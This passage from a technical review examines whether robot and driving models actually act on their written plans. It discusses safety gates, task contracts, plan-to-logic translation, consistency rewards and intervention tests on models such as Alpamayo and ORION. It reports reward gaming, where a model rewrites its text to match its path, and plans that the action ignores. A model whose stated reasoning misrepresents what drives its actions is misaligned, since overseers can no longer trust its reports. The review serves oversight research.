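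The same formula applies to every step of any plan, so it checks only safety. To check consistency with the plan as well, a designer would add a condition taken from the step itself, such as "eventually inside aisle 3".

In four simulated runs, the learned formula also missed violations near people who were standing still, because the time to collision stayed large. For those runs, Nukapotula and colleagues used a distance limit of 1.25 m instead. As in the tailgating example, a measurable quantity can fail to match the idea it was meant to represent.

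### Contracts, and the fields a commitment needs

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, combine several kinds of condition in one document. In their system, SafeGate, a language model first lists the hazards in a command, given the scene, the robot's abilities and what it knows about the person being served. The system matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules then choose one of three outcomes:

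- **Reject** the command if it involves a severe hazard that no condition could prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
- **Defer** to a person if critical information is missing, if a hazard has no template, if nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented, or if the language model is unsure about a critical hazard.
- **Authorise** the command otherwise.

Given the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the system asks for the daughter's age if that information is missing and it marks it as critical. Once it authorises the command, it fills in the matching templates to produce a task safety contract with three parts. Invariants, such as keeping the mug upright, must hold throughout. Guards must hold before a particular action; for example, the recipient must be seated before the robot hands over the mug. Abort conditions, such as a person stepping into the robot's path,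 stop the robot at once. These three examples are illustrations, not templates from SafeGate. The system checks the robot's plan against the contract in simulation before execution and monitors the contract while the robot moves.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 93% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. It often failed to ask when a command was ambiguous, deferring on only 28% of those. Used alone, GPT-4o, the model inside SafeGate, deferred on 91% of the ambiguous commands but also on 48% of the safe ones. Obi and colleagues wrote the hazard templates themselves and the benchmark is synthetic, so performance in real homes could be worse. The results also come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

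A contract compiled from hazards is still a safety check, but the format would suit a binding commitment well if the conditions came from the plan. For "pick up the soup", a complete commitment might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The soup can that the vision system is tracking as item 14, and nothing else |
| Action | Grasp and lift |
| Limits | Hand speed below 0.3 m/s; hand within 10 cm of the planned path |
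| Duration | Finish within 4 seconds of starting |
| Expiry | Void 6 seconds after the image behind the plan, or once an approved plan replaces it |
| Conditions for abandoning | Someone gives a stop command; a hand comes within 30 cm; the can moves more than 5 cm |

The object field needs a tracked item, not just a word, because there may be two cans of soup on the table. Without "nothing else", an arm that picked up both the soup and the cream cheese would pass the check. Duration limits how long the movement may take. Expiry limits how long the robot may rely on an old view of the scene, so an arm that hasn't started after six seconds should look again before moving.

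With the conditions for abandoning, an arm that jerks back from a child's hand is keeping its commitment, not breaking it.

The model's sentence supplies only the first two fields. A designer will usually write the rest once, as defaults for each type of action. An overseer who approves "pick up the soup" is also approving those defaults, so the approval screen should probably show them.

### When the translation is wrong

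Even a flawless verifier will enforce the wrong thing if the plan is mistranslated. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, measured how often language models translate correctly into linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events and what to avoid, but not measured quantities. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct on 91% of instructions for a robot visiting numbered places, 74% of sentences that required more complicated nested formulas and 97% of commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower on all three.

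At 91% accuracy per sentence, a five-sentence plan would come through entirely correct only 62% of the time, if errors are independent.

Schön and colleagues' own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For simpler instructions, it answers a fixed catalogue of questions, such as whether the instruction includes a place to avoid, and builds the formula from the answers. Every output is a valid formula, but not always the right one. For the numbered places, the catalogue could express 674 of the 678 intended formulas, yet the translator was correct only 80% of the time. Almost all the errors therefore came from wrong answers to the questions, and a syntax check would have caught none of them.

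Sometimes the sentence itself has more than one correct translation. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The avoidance could apply only to C or to the whole task:

$$\varphi_1 = F_{[0,10]}B \;\lor\; \big(F_{[0,10]}C \land G_{[0,10]}\lnot A\big)$$

$$\varphi_2 = F_{[0,10]}(B \lor C) \;\land\; G_{[0,10]}\lnot A$$

A robot that drives through A to reach B satisfies $\varphi_1$ but violates $\varphi_2$. Fushimi and colleagues' method keeps both readings and scores each by how strongly a grammar parser supports it. The method gave the looser reading, $\varphi_1$, 68% and the stricter one, $\varphi_2$, 32%, so a translator that kept only the most likely reading would have let the robot drive through A. When they asked ChatGPT for every reading of five ambiguous sentences, it found 11 of the 14, and in some of its errors the period for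 avoiding A began at the wrong moment.

A cautious option is to require the robot to satisfy every plausible reading. This works here because any path that satisfies $\varphi_2$ also satisfies $\varphi_1$. If readings conflict, the robot has to ask for clarification or write a clearer plan.

Translations that are too strict tend to be easier to notice than ones that are too loose, because the robot keeps stopping for no good reason. With a loose translation, every action passes and the log shows no problems. Nukapotula and colleagues report a visible failure in which a conventional planner solved none of the 75 tasks whose goals used words such as "heated" where the planning file had "hot". Their own system, which uses a language model to match the words once per task, solved 98.5% of all the tasks in that test, affected or not. But if the model had matched "heated" to "cool", VAL would have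 accepted a plan that put the food in the fridge.

Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing people example trajectories that each reading would allow, since most people can judge a path more easily than a formula. This is practical for a designer testing a translator or a person approving a long task, but not for every three-second step.

For short steps, it may be better to avoid translating free text. The model could fill in the commitment's fields directly, choosing from a fixed list of actions and tracked objects, and a template could turn the fields into the sentence that people see. The overseer and the gate would then work from the same commitment. The model could still choose the wrong object, but the screen would show "pick up the cream cheese", so someone could notice the mistake.

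## Building a controller that follows the plan

When an arm reaches for the wrong object, a gate can block it but can't redirect it to the right one. If the controller often departs from its plan, the robot will spend much of its time stopped. A designer therefore needs a controller that usually follows the plan on its own. Whether a controller does this depends on how it receives the plan and how the developers trained it.

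### Three architectures, and where images bypass the plan

The simplest design uses one network for both text and movement, as in AutoVLA, one of the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested. AutoVLA turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and generates its reasoning as text tokens. It then generates action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement in a fixed codebook. The network can look up information from any earlier token through a mechanism called attention, so an action token can draw on the words "slow down", the image of the crossing, or both. The robot arm in *Do What You Say* alternates between writing and moving, and its actions can also draw directly on the images.

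In a second design, used in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a separate model does the planning and sends short commands to a low-level policy. The policy turns each command and its own camera images into movements. Even if the designer withholds the user's request from the policy, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5's action expert, the policy can still act on the images alone. If there is only one object on the table, for example, the policy could pick it up whatever the command was.

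A separate planner helps someone building a gate because it sends its command as an explicit message, which the gate can log, block or replace before the policy receives it. But some systems with separate stages don't pass words between them. Manalu and colleagues explain that the driving model ORION writes answers to questions about the scene, but its path generator receives a learned vector called a planning token. Reading ORION's text therefore doesn't show a person the message that the path generator receives.

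NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use a third design, in which a separate action expert reads both the images and the plan from the language model's memory. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, describe the data flow:

1. The language model processes the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt.
2. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as "nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side". NVIDIA calls this a chain of causation.
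3. While doing both, it stores two vectors per token at every layer. This store is the key-value cache.
4. The action expert starts with random noise and refines it over ten steps into a list of accelerations and curvatures. At every step, each layer of the expert can look up anything in the cache of the matching language-model layer.
5. A simple model of vehicle motion turns the list into a path.

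The cache holds the images, the car's motion and the prompt alongside the reasoning, so the expert can plan a path without using the reasoning. Kim and colleagues used 100 driving clips to estimate which tokens mattered most when the model wrote text and when it produced a path. In the late layers, the text depended mostly on text tokens, while the path still depended on images and recent motion as well as text.

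### Turning the plan's influence up and down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, removed only the reasoning from the cache of Alpamayo 1.5. They tested the model in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, where a car passed a scene if it stayed on the road and caused no collision. The model passed 252 of 300 scenes with its reasoning and 243 without. They ran each scene only once, so the difference could be chance. The expert could drive nearly as well from the images and recent motion alone.

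They also built a dial for the plan's influence. At each of the ten steps, the expert calculates a correction to its draft path twice, once with the reasoning in the cache and once without. The step then uses

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the correction to one acceleration value is 0.1 without the reasoning and −0.5 with it (invented numbers). A weight $w$ of 1 gives the original model's correction of −0.5. A weight of 0.5 gives −0.2, and a weight of 2 gives −1.1, so the car brakes harder than it would under the original model.

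Raising the weight may make a controller follow its plan more closely without retraining, but it made the driving worse. On recorded scenes where people had rated possible paths, the average score fell from 8.24 at a weight of 1 to 7.97 at a weight of 2. Some of the plans were wrong, and one included a lane change that the road didn't allow. Weights above 1 may also lead the expert to make corrections unlike any it learned from.

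Seo and Joa got their best results by training a small controller to choose the weight at every step. It passed 262 scenes and reduced at-fault collisions from 13 to 7. But the controller could weaken the plan's influence wherever that led to a better path, so the plan was not binding. Adding a strict consistency gate after the controller might block some of the actions that improved the driving.

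### Learning from demonstrations with plans

Most training starts with recordings of people driving or operating a robot, to which annotators have added plans. In *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), the annotator starts from a moment just before the driver acts, typically half a second before the car changes speed or direction. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Only then do they watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write a short explanation linking the decision to causes they have already listed.

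This order keeps the explanation from citing something that hadn't happened yet. The fixed list also rules out sentences like "be cautious", which don't commit the car to any specific action. NVIDIA produced 700,000 labelled clips. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

The annotator still writes the explanation after seeing what the driver did. The explanation and the driving therefore agree in nearly every example, and the images are usually enough to predict both. A model can learn from the image of a pedestrian both to write "slow down" and to brake, without learning to brake because of the sentence.

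One remedy is to record scenes where the images alone don't determine what the robot should do. If the same table appears in one recording with "pick up the soup" and in another with "pick up the cream cheese", only the words show which way the arm should go. This fits the finding by Cercola and colleagues that a plan helps most when it contains information the observation doesn't determine.

During training, the developers penalise errors in both text and movement, usually with a weighted sum:

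$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{action}}$$

For Alpamayo, Kim and colleagues give the two parts as

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) \qquad L_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t, t; h) - (a - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

The text loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token $y_j$ of the annotator's text, given the input $x$ and the tokens before it. For the action loss, the developers mix the recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, where $t$ is the movement's share of the mixture. The expert uses the cache $h$ to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. The action loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many mixtures.

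When both losses train the same network, a high $\lambda$ favours accurate movement over good text. Alpamayo-R1's training mostly avoids this trade-off by blocking the expert's errors from changing the language model. But the language model also learns to write the path as 128 tokens, alongside about 40 tokens of reasoning. If every token counts equally, about three quarters of the language model's training signal comes from the path.

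Neither loss compares the text with the movement. The expert also trains on the annotators' text, so it isn't trained on the mistaken plans the model will sometimes write on the road. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that training on demonstrations doesn't explicitly enforce agreement between reasoning and path.

### Rewarding agreement between plan and action

Reinforcement learning can target that agreement directly, because the model produces its own text and path and receives a score for the pair. NVIDIA's score has three parts. A separate reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the annotated explanation. A path score penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. The third part is the consistency reward, which a program calculates as follows:

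1. It converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
2. It extracts the intended behaviour from the text.
3. It compares the two using fixed rules, separately for speed and steering.
4. It gives a reward of 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. Text that it can't convert into a decision on the fixed list also gets 0.

If the text is "slow down and nudge left", a path that brakes and moves left gets a consistency reward of 1, while a path that brakes but goes straight gets 0. The reward doesn't depend on the stated reason, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the speed bump" get the same score.

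The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several text-and-path pairs for the same scene. It subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ from each pair's reward $r_i$ to get an advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. In NVIDIA's version, each pair influences training in proportion to $e^{\beta A_i}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly better pairs count. Suppose four of six pairs are consistent and the other rewards are equal. The consistent pairs have an advantage of 0.33 and the others −0.67, so with $\beta = 1$ each consistent pair counts 2.7 times as much as an inconsistent one. A penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier version.

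NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the table, path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
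| Plus reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only the reasoning raised its grade by 45%, but the path matched the text less often than before. This should concern anyone who improves a robot's explanations without checking its movements. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency by 37% over the starting model and cut the path error by 9%.

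A score of 0.85 still leaves a mismatch in about one plan in seven. In Seo and Joa's simulations, the car made a new plan every 2.5 seconds. At that rate, a gate using NVIDIA's rules would flag a mismatch about every 17 seconds.

The model can also earn the consistency reward by changing its text to fit its path. The reasoning reward limits this by comparing the text with the annotated explanation, so a designer shouldn't use the consistency reward alone. The reinforcement learning works through the path tokens, but the car follows the path from the action expert. A developer should therefore measure consistency on the expert's paths, which a gate will have to check.

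*Alpamayo-R1* also compares a model that writes reasoning with one trained on the same clips to produce only a path. In difficult scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's path with reasoning and 0.99 m without. In 75 simulated scenes, the reasoning model left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Its rate of close encounters was 3% compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the distance driven between such events was 0.50 km compared with 0.38 km. Some of these gains could come from better learning in the shared network, as in the models that Lu and colleagues trained, rather than from the car acting on its text.

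### The published model and the released ones

The consistency score of 0.85 comes from the small research model, so it isn't a reliable guide to the Alpamayo-R1 that anyone can download. Manalu and colleagues describe the released R1 as trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that R1's successor was trained with reinforcement learning.

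The two released models seem to differ in more than reinforcement learning, although Manalu and colleagues say that is the only difference. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, and NVIDIA describes it as using a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing R1's text changed its path three to five times less than replacing 1.5's, but reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

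The current model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, 2 billion of them in the action expert. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning too. It can also output its intention as a short label, such as "yield" or "change lanes", and NVIDIA suggests that an evaluator could check these labels against the path. The labels would suit a gate well because it could use them without interpreting a sentence. In NVIDIA's example code, however, the label and the path come from separate calls to the model. Each call generates its own reasoning, so a gate built on that code could compare a path with an intention based on different reasoning. A designer should make sure both come from the same run.

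### Sending the controller only a verified goal

A stricter approach restricts the information that reaches the controller. *ProGAL-VLA* describes a robot arm with a bottleneck between planning and movement. A planning model turns the instruction into a short template, such as "grasp green mug". An object detector and a depth estimator list the objects in view with their 3D positions. A program then picks the object that fits the template, and the controller receives a vector describing that object, but not the instruction or the template.

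*ProGAL-VLA* expresses the effect in terms of information. Write $I(X;Y)$ for how much knowing $X$ reveals about $Y$. Let $L$ be the instruction, $g$ the verified goal, $a$ the action, $O$ the observation and $q$ the arm's own state. Then

$$I(L; a \mid O, q) = I(L; g \mid O, q) - I(L; g \mid a, O, q)$$

The last term can't be negative, so the instruction can't influence the action more than it influences the goal. This is only an upper limit. An arm that always grabbed the nearest object would also satisfy the equation. The two terms on the right would be equal, and the instruction would have no influence on the action.

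Images can still bypass the plan if the controller receives them directly. *ProGAL-VLA* formally defines the controller as taking the observation and the arm's state as well as the goal, which allows this, but another passage says the goal vector is the only input.

In simulated tests, the arm handled the wrong object in 6.3% of attempts, compared with 41.2% for OpenVLA, the model that *ProGAL-VLA* uses as the basis of its controller. The success rate rose from 41.2% to 82.1%. The system also gained a planner, an object detector and depth estimates, so the bottleneck wasn't the only change. Without a training loss that rewards matching each template to the right object, the arm handled the wrong object in 22.4% of attempts.

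The verified goal is close to the object field of a checkable commitment, so a gate could use it directly. But the equations define the goal only as an object. The word "grasp" doesn't pass through the bottleneck, so the controller isn't told whether to lift the mug or push it. If two green mugs fit the template, the program picks the one with the higher detection confidence, which may not be the one the person meant.

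The bottleneck makes the robot slower to react to anything outside the goal. The planner runs once per task, or again when the program can't find a matching object. If the mug moves, the goal can move with it, because the detector keeps updating the list. But if someone starts pouring hot tea into the mug, the planner doesn't run again, because the program still finds a green mug. A controller that receives only the goal vector also has no information about a hand between the arm and the mug. Giving it the images would let it avoid the hand, but would also let it use them to bypass the plan again. The other option is to keep the bottleneck and put a separate safety check, with its own sensors, below the controller.

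### Reasoning without words

Some developers are moving away from written plans altogether. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that text is too coarse to guide movement. A step like "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks, so it barely helps in choosing the next chunk, and words convey exact positions and forces poorly.

Their model generates a series of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and never turns them into text. An encoder compresses the vectors into a code, and a decoder turns the code into a form the action generator can use. To keep the model from developing a code that only it can use, the developers also give the code to a copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the original's. The training loss rises if the copy can't use the code to predict the right movements.

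Wu, Matsushima and Ota report that average subtask success on two real robots was 26.3% and 40.4% higher than with π0.5. In simulation, the success rate with objects in new positions rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. They call the reasoning "verifiable" in the sense that another copy of the model can act on it, but a person can't read the vectors, and a consistency check has no stated plan to compare with the action.

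Speed is another reason to drop the text. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a full cycle takes 99 milliseconds, and writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of them. A car at 50 km/h travels almost a metre in those 70 milliseconds. A few vectors would probably take less time to generate, although Wu, Matsushima and Ota's model also produces them one after another.

A developer could also train such a model to write a sentence for people to read. But if the action generator uses only the vectors, the sentence plays no part in producing the movement. A gate that enforced the sentence could still prevent some wrong actions, but it might have to block actions often because the controller would have no built-in tendency to follow the sentence.

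Designers who need both speed and a readable plan can have the model write the plan less often, as in π0.5. This spreads the computation for the text over several seconds, but the robot then acts on an older plan.

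## Testing whether the plan really drives the action

When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model for agreement between plan and path, agreement rose. The plan still may not cause the path, because the model could produce both from the same camera images. Finding out requires an intervention test, in which a tester replaces the plan, holds everything else fixed and measures how the action changes.

### Why agreement is not enough

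Suppose a car drives through 200 scenes, half with a pedestrian on the crossing and half with a clear road. In each half, the model writes the correct plan 95% of the time ("slow down" for a pedestrian, "keep speed" on a clear road), and the car takes the correct action 95% of the time. Suppose also that the controller ignores the text completely, so mistakes in the text and mistakes in the driving are independent. Plan and action will still agree in 90.5% of the scenes (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

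Now the tester inserts the plan "keep speed" in all 100 pedestrian scenes. The car still brakes in about 95 of them, because the images haven't changed. If the plan fully controlled the car, the car wouldn't brake in any of them.

In the earlier notation, agreement depends on the plans $z$ that the model tends to write after an observation $o$. An intervention test holds $o$ fixed and compares $p(a \mid z, o)$ with $p(a \mid z', o)$, where $z'$ is a plan the tester chose.

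Low agreement can mislead too. A car may slow down early because of its text, then crawl towards the crossing at a steady speed while the model keeps writing "slow down". A consistency check would count those later moments as mismatches, even though the text had already slowed the car.

### How to run the test

1. Choose scenes that leave the action open, such as a table with both soup and cream cheese on it. If the scene allows only one sensible action, a controller that uses the plan and one that ignores it will behave alike.
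2. Record the model's own plan and action. Many controllers start from random noise, so reuse the same noise in every later run. Otherwise the action will change by itself.
3. Re-insert the model's own plan, using the software that will insert the replacements. The action should stay the same.
4. Insert each replacement in turn and record the new action.
5. Subtract the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each other replacement.
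6. Check whether the action changed in the direction the new plan describes.
7. Repeat the test while the robot keeps moving under the replacement plan, because small changes can build up.

These are the main replacements for the plan "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing":

| Replacement | Example | What a change in the action suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own plan | The same sentence | The test software is altering the action |
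| Paraphrase | "Reduce speed because someone is crossing" | The controller is sensitive to wording |
| Nonsense | A row of full stops of the same length | The controller needs real words |
| Blank | No text | The controller needs something in that place |
| Reversed plan | "Keep your speed because the crossing is clear" | The controller responds to meaning, if the car brakes less |
| Plan from another scene | "Nudge left around the stopped truck" | The same, with text the model could have written |

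Re-inserting a model's own plan can reveal problems with the test. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA with software that accidentally doubled the markers around each inserted plan. When they re-inserted the model's own plan in one situation, the first action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. They didn't measure whether the extra markers affected the robot's success rate, so some of the effects they report could be slightly too large or too small.

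A change of zero isn't fully reassuring either, because a tester would also see it if the inserted text never reached the controller. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the controller's inputs directly. For the Alpamayo models, the stored key-value cache was bit-for-bit identical after re-insertion, and other texts did change the path.

For the fifth step, let $a_{\text{own}}$ be the path under the model's own plan, $a_T$ the path under replacement $T$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path under the paraphrase. Let $D$ be the average distance between matching points on two paths. Manalu and colleagues define the effect of a replacement as

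$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

If the reversed plan moves the path by 1 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m (invented figures), the effect of the reversal is the difference, 0.6 m. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the path more than the reversal does.

The sixth step is necessary because a distance has no sign, so a car that speeds up after reading "stop" gets the same score as one that slows down by the same amount.

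Editing the plan as lightly as possible may also help, since a controller might react to an inserted plan just because it looks out of place. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a model whose navigation score fell from 72% to 12% when the researchers inserted the same fixed text everywhere. The score fell similarly when they changed the directions in plans the model had written for each scene. The model could still have been copying the word "left" or "right" without using the rest of the plan, but the text clearly controlled its decision. The effect on its path was much smaller, with the average path error rising only from 1.83 m to 2.00 m under the fixed text.

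### High agreement without a response to meaning

VLADriveBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, shows how much agreement and influence can differ. They ran three models in simulated scenes, each with one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They compared each model's text with its speed, using the lenient rules for accelerating, maintaining and decelerating described earlier.

ORION had the best agreement overall. Its plans and actions matched 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5 was much less consistent. As it approached a stopped car blocking its lane, agreement fell from 96% at more than 20 m to 13% between 10 and 20 m.

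Nguyen and colleagues next replaced ORION's text with their own while the car drove on an empty city street. With a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and an instruction to stop, the car's average speed rose from 6.45 m/s to 8.17 m/s, and the number of moments when it braked fell from about 20 per run to 1. A text about a red light had nearly the same effect. Of their handwritten texts, only an instruction to accelerate made the car brake more than usual.

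They also took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a run. The table shows the effect on how far the model planned to travel in the next three seconds.

| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Text ORION wrote before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

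Shuffling the words made almost no difference, and repeating a single word nearly doubled the effect. Before braking, ORION even wrote an instruction to maintain speed and follow the lane. The text influenced the path, but not through its meaning. ORION's high agreement therefore came from the text and the path responding separately to the same images, as in the example of the 200 scenes.

This also shows the risk of using only one replacement. A tester who inserted the original text and saw the car slow down in four steps out of five might have concluded that ORION's reasoning controlled its speed.

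### Lower agreement with a response to meaning

Alpamayo 1.5 passed the tests that ORION failed. On the same empty street, the sentence "stop for the stationary car in the lane" shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by an average of 0.39 m. A similar sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m.

These small changes grow when the car keeps driving under the inserted text. A steady deceleration that shortens the distance travelled by 0.39 m in two seconds would shorten it by about 3.4 m in 5.9 seconds, but in the simulator the car travelled 20.1 m less than usual in that time. The effect of the instruction to accelerate didn't build up in the same way, perhaps because the car was already driving freely on an empty road.

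On a quiet suburban route, the model often wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

The stop sentences also shortened the older Alpamayo-R1's planned path, but by only 4 to 7 cm, six to eight times less than for Alpamayo 1.5. This gap is wider than the overall one given earlier.

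### Matches that come from lenient scoring

The agreement scores for the Alpamayo models are less informative than they look. Nguyen and colleagues examined moments when the cars were travelling at 2 to 4 m/s. When ORION's text called for acceleration, its main action was to accelerate in 1,357 of 1,429 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's main action was to maintain speed in all 1,204 cases where its text called for acceleration, and in 920 of the 921 cases where its text called for slowing down.

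Almost all the matches came from an overlap in the scoring rules, where even the smallest rise in speed also counts as accelerating and the smallest drop as decelerating. The car's main action was the same whatever it wrote, and tiny changes in the target decided whether it got credit.

The scoring may also treat the models unequally. If the target speed is for the next tenth of a second, a car at 3 m/s would need to brake quite hard, at 3 m/s², to cross the rules' 10% threshold. ORION uses a different controller to turn its path into a target speed, so its targets may differ more from its current speed even when it plans a similar path.

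Before relying on an agreement score, a designer should count how many matches would remain if each plan and each action could belong to only one class. Measuring speed over a second or two would also help to detect ordinary braking.

### Four driving models on recorded scenes

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real driving instead of simulated streets. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's own driving data, repeating each test with three random seeds. To put the results on a common scale, they blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. Each result in the table is the effect of a replacement, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, divided by the effect of blanking the cameras.

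| Model and data | Blank | Nonsense | Another scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having normal-looking text than on what the text meant. Removing AutoVLA's plan moved its path two to three times as far as changing the decision in the plan did. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase, which fits what Nguyen and colleagues found in the simulator.

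Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the plan's meaning moved its path, 14% to 19% as far as blanking its cameras did. Removing the plan moved the path no further than rewording it did.

This last result makes sense if the model's plan usually repeats what its action expert can already get from the images. Removing a redundant plan then changes little, while replacing it with a conflicting one gives the action expert new information. This explanation also fits Seo and Joa's finding that Alpamayo 1.5 passed nearly as many simulated scenes without its reasoning as with it. A tester who tried only a blank plan would wrongly conclude that the text had no influence.

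A model's text and path can agree on left and right even if the text doesn't control the path. In the earlier figures, AutoVLA's text and path agreed in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, against 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, but AutoVLA responded less to changes of meaning. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as an input, which could explain why its text and path agree.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased an object named in the model's plan, such as a stopped truck, and had the model generate a new plan. The new plans no longer mentioned the erased object, but the new paths didn't always match them. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's plan changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. A gate should therefore not treat a sensible, up-to-date plan as evidence that the action has changed too.

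### Making sense of the results for Alpamayo 1.5

The findings on Alpamayo 1.5 seem to conflict, partly because the tests measured different things. Its text slowed it by 20 m on an empty street, but its stated direction matched its path less often than a coin toss would.

The 20 m figure reflects speed, while the left-or-right figure depends on how far to the side the path ended, which is a crude measure. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so at 10 m/s its path is 64 m long. On a gentle bend with a radius of 400 m, staying in the lane moves the endpoint about 5 m to one side, so a 1 m nudge around a parked truck would barely register. The median difference between paths whose text stated left and those whose text stated right was 7.06 m for AutoVLA and 0.01 m for Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA's larger difference suggests that many of its statements were about real turns, which are much easier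 to detect.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, also warn that a curve in the road can look like a sideways manoeuvre. They compared Alpamayo 1.5's plans and paths by hand, taking the road into account, and found that the path matched the plan in 74 of 100 cases. This figure can't replace 71 out of 155, because the cases included statements about speed as well as direction, and Yu and colleagues had already removed plans that were wrong about the scene. It does suggest that the model's overall agreement is better than chance, but the path still didn't match in about a quarter of cases where the plan was sound.

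Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model. Manalu and colleagues used familiar data, and the model still responded to changes in meaning.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a clear example from familiar data. Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its stated plan was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When they replaced this with a correct plan to stop, the car slowed down, and the error of the best of six proposed paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. Correcting the model's plans throughout 300 difficult simulated drives also increased the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after those statements went from −8.4 m/s to −24.0 m/s. This is weaker evidence, because if these are totals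 for all 300 drives, the average drop after each statement was only about 0.004 m/s.

The 19% effect sounds weak because it is measured against a drastic change, blanking every camera. In absolute terms, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did. That is more than half the width of a typical lane, which is enough to matter on a road.

One result remains hard to fit in. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on a single scene in which a car accelerates through a green light. They inserted five conflicting plans:

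- be cautious because a pedestrian is approaching;
- brake hard for a red light;
- accelerate through the junction;
- turn left;
- turn right.

The path stayed the same every time, even with the camera images and the car's recent motion hidden. OpenREAD, another driving model, did respond to the plans, but only with the images hidden.

A single scene is weaker evidence than hundreds, and the text may have little effect when the light is clearly green. But it is surprising that the text still had no effect when the model had no images or motion history to use instead. Chembu and colleagues describe no check that the inserted text reached the path generator, so a fault in the insertion could also explain the result.

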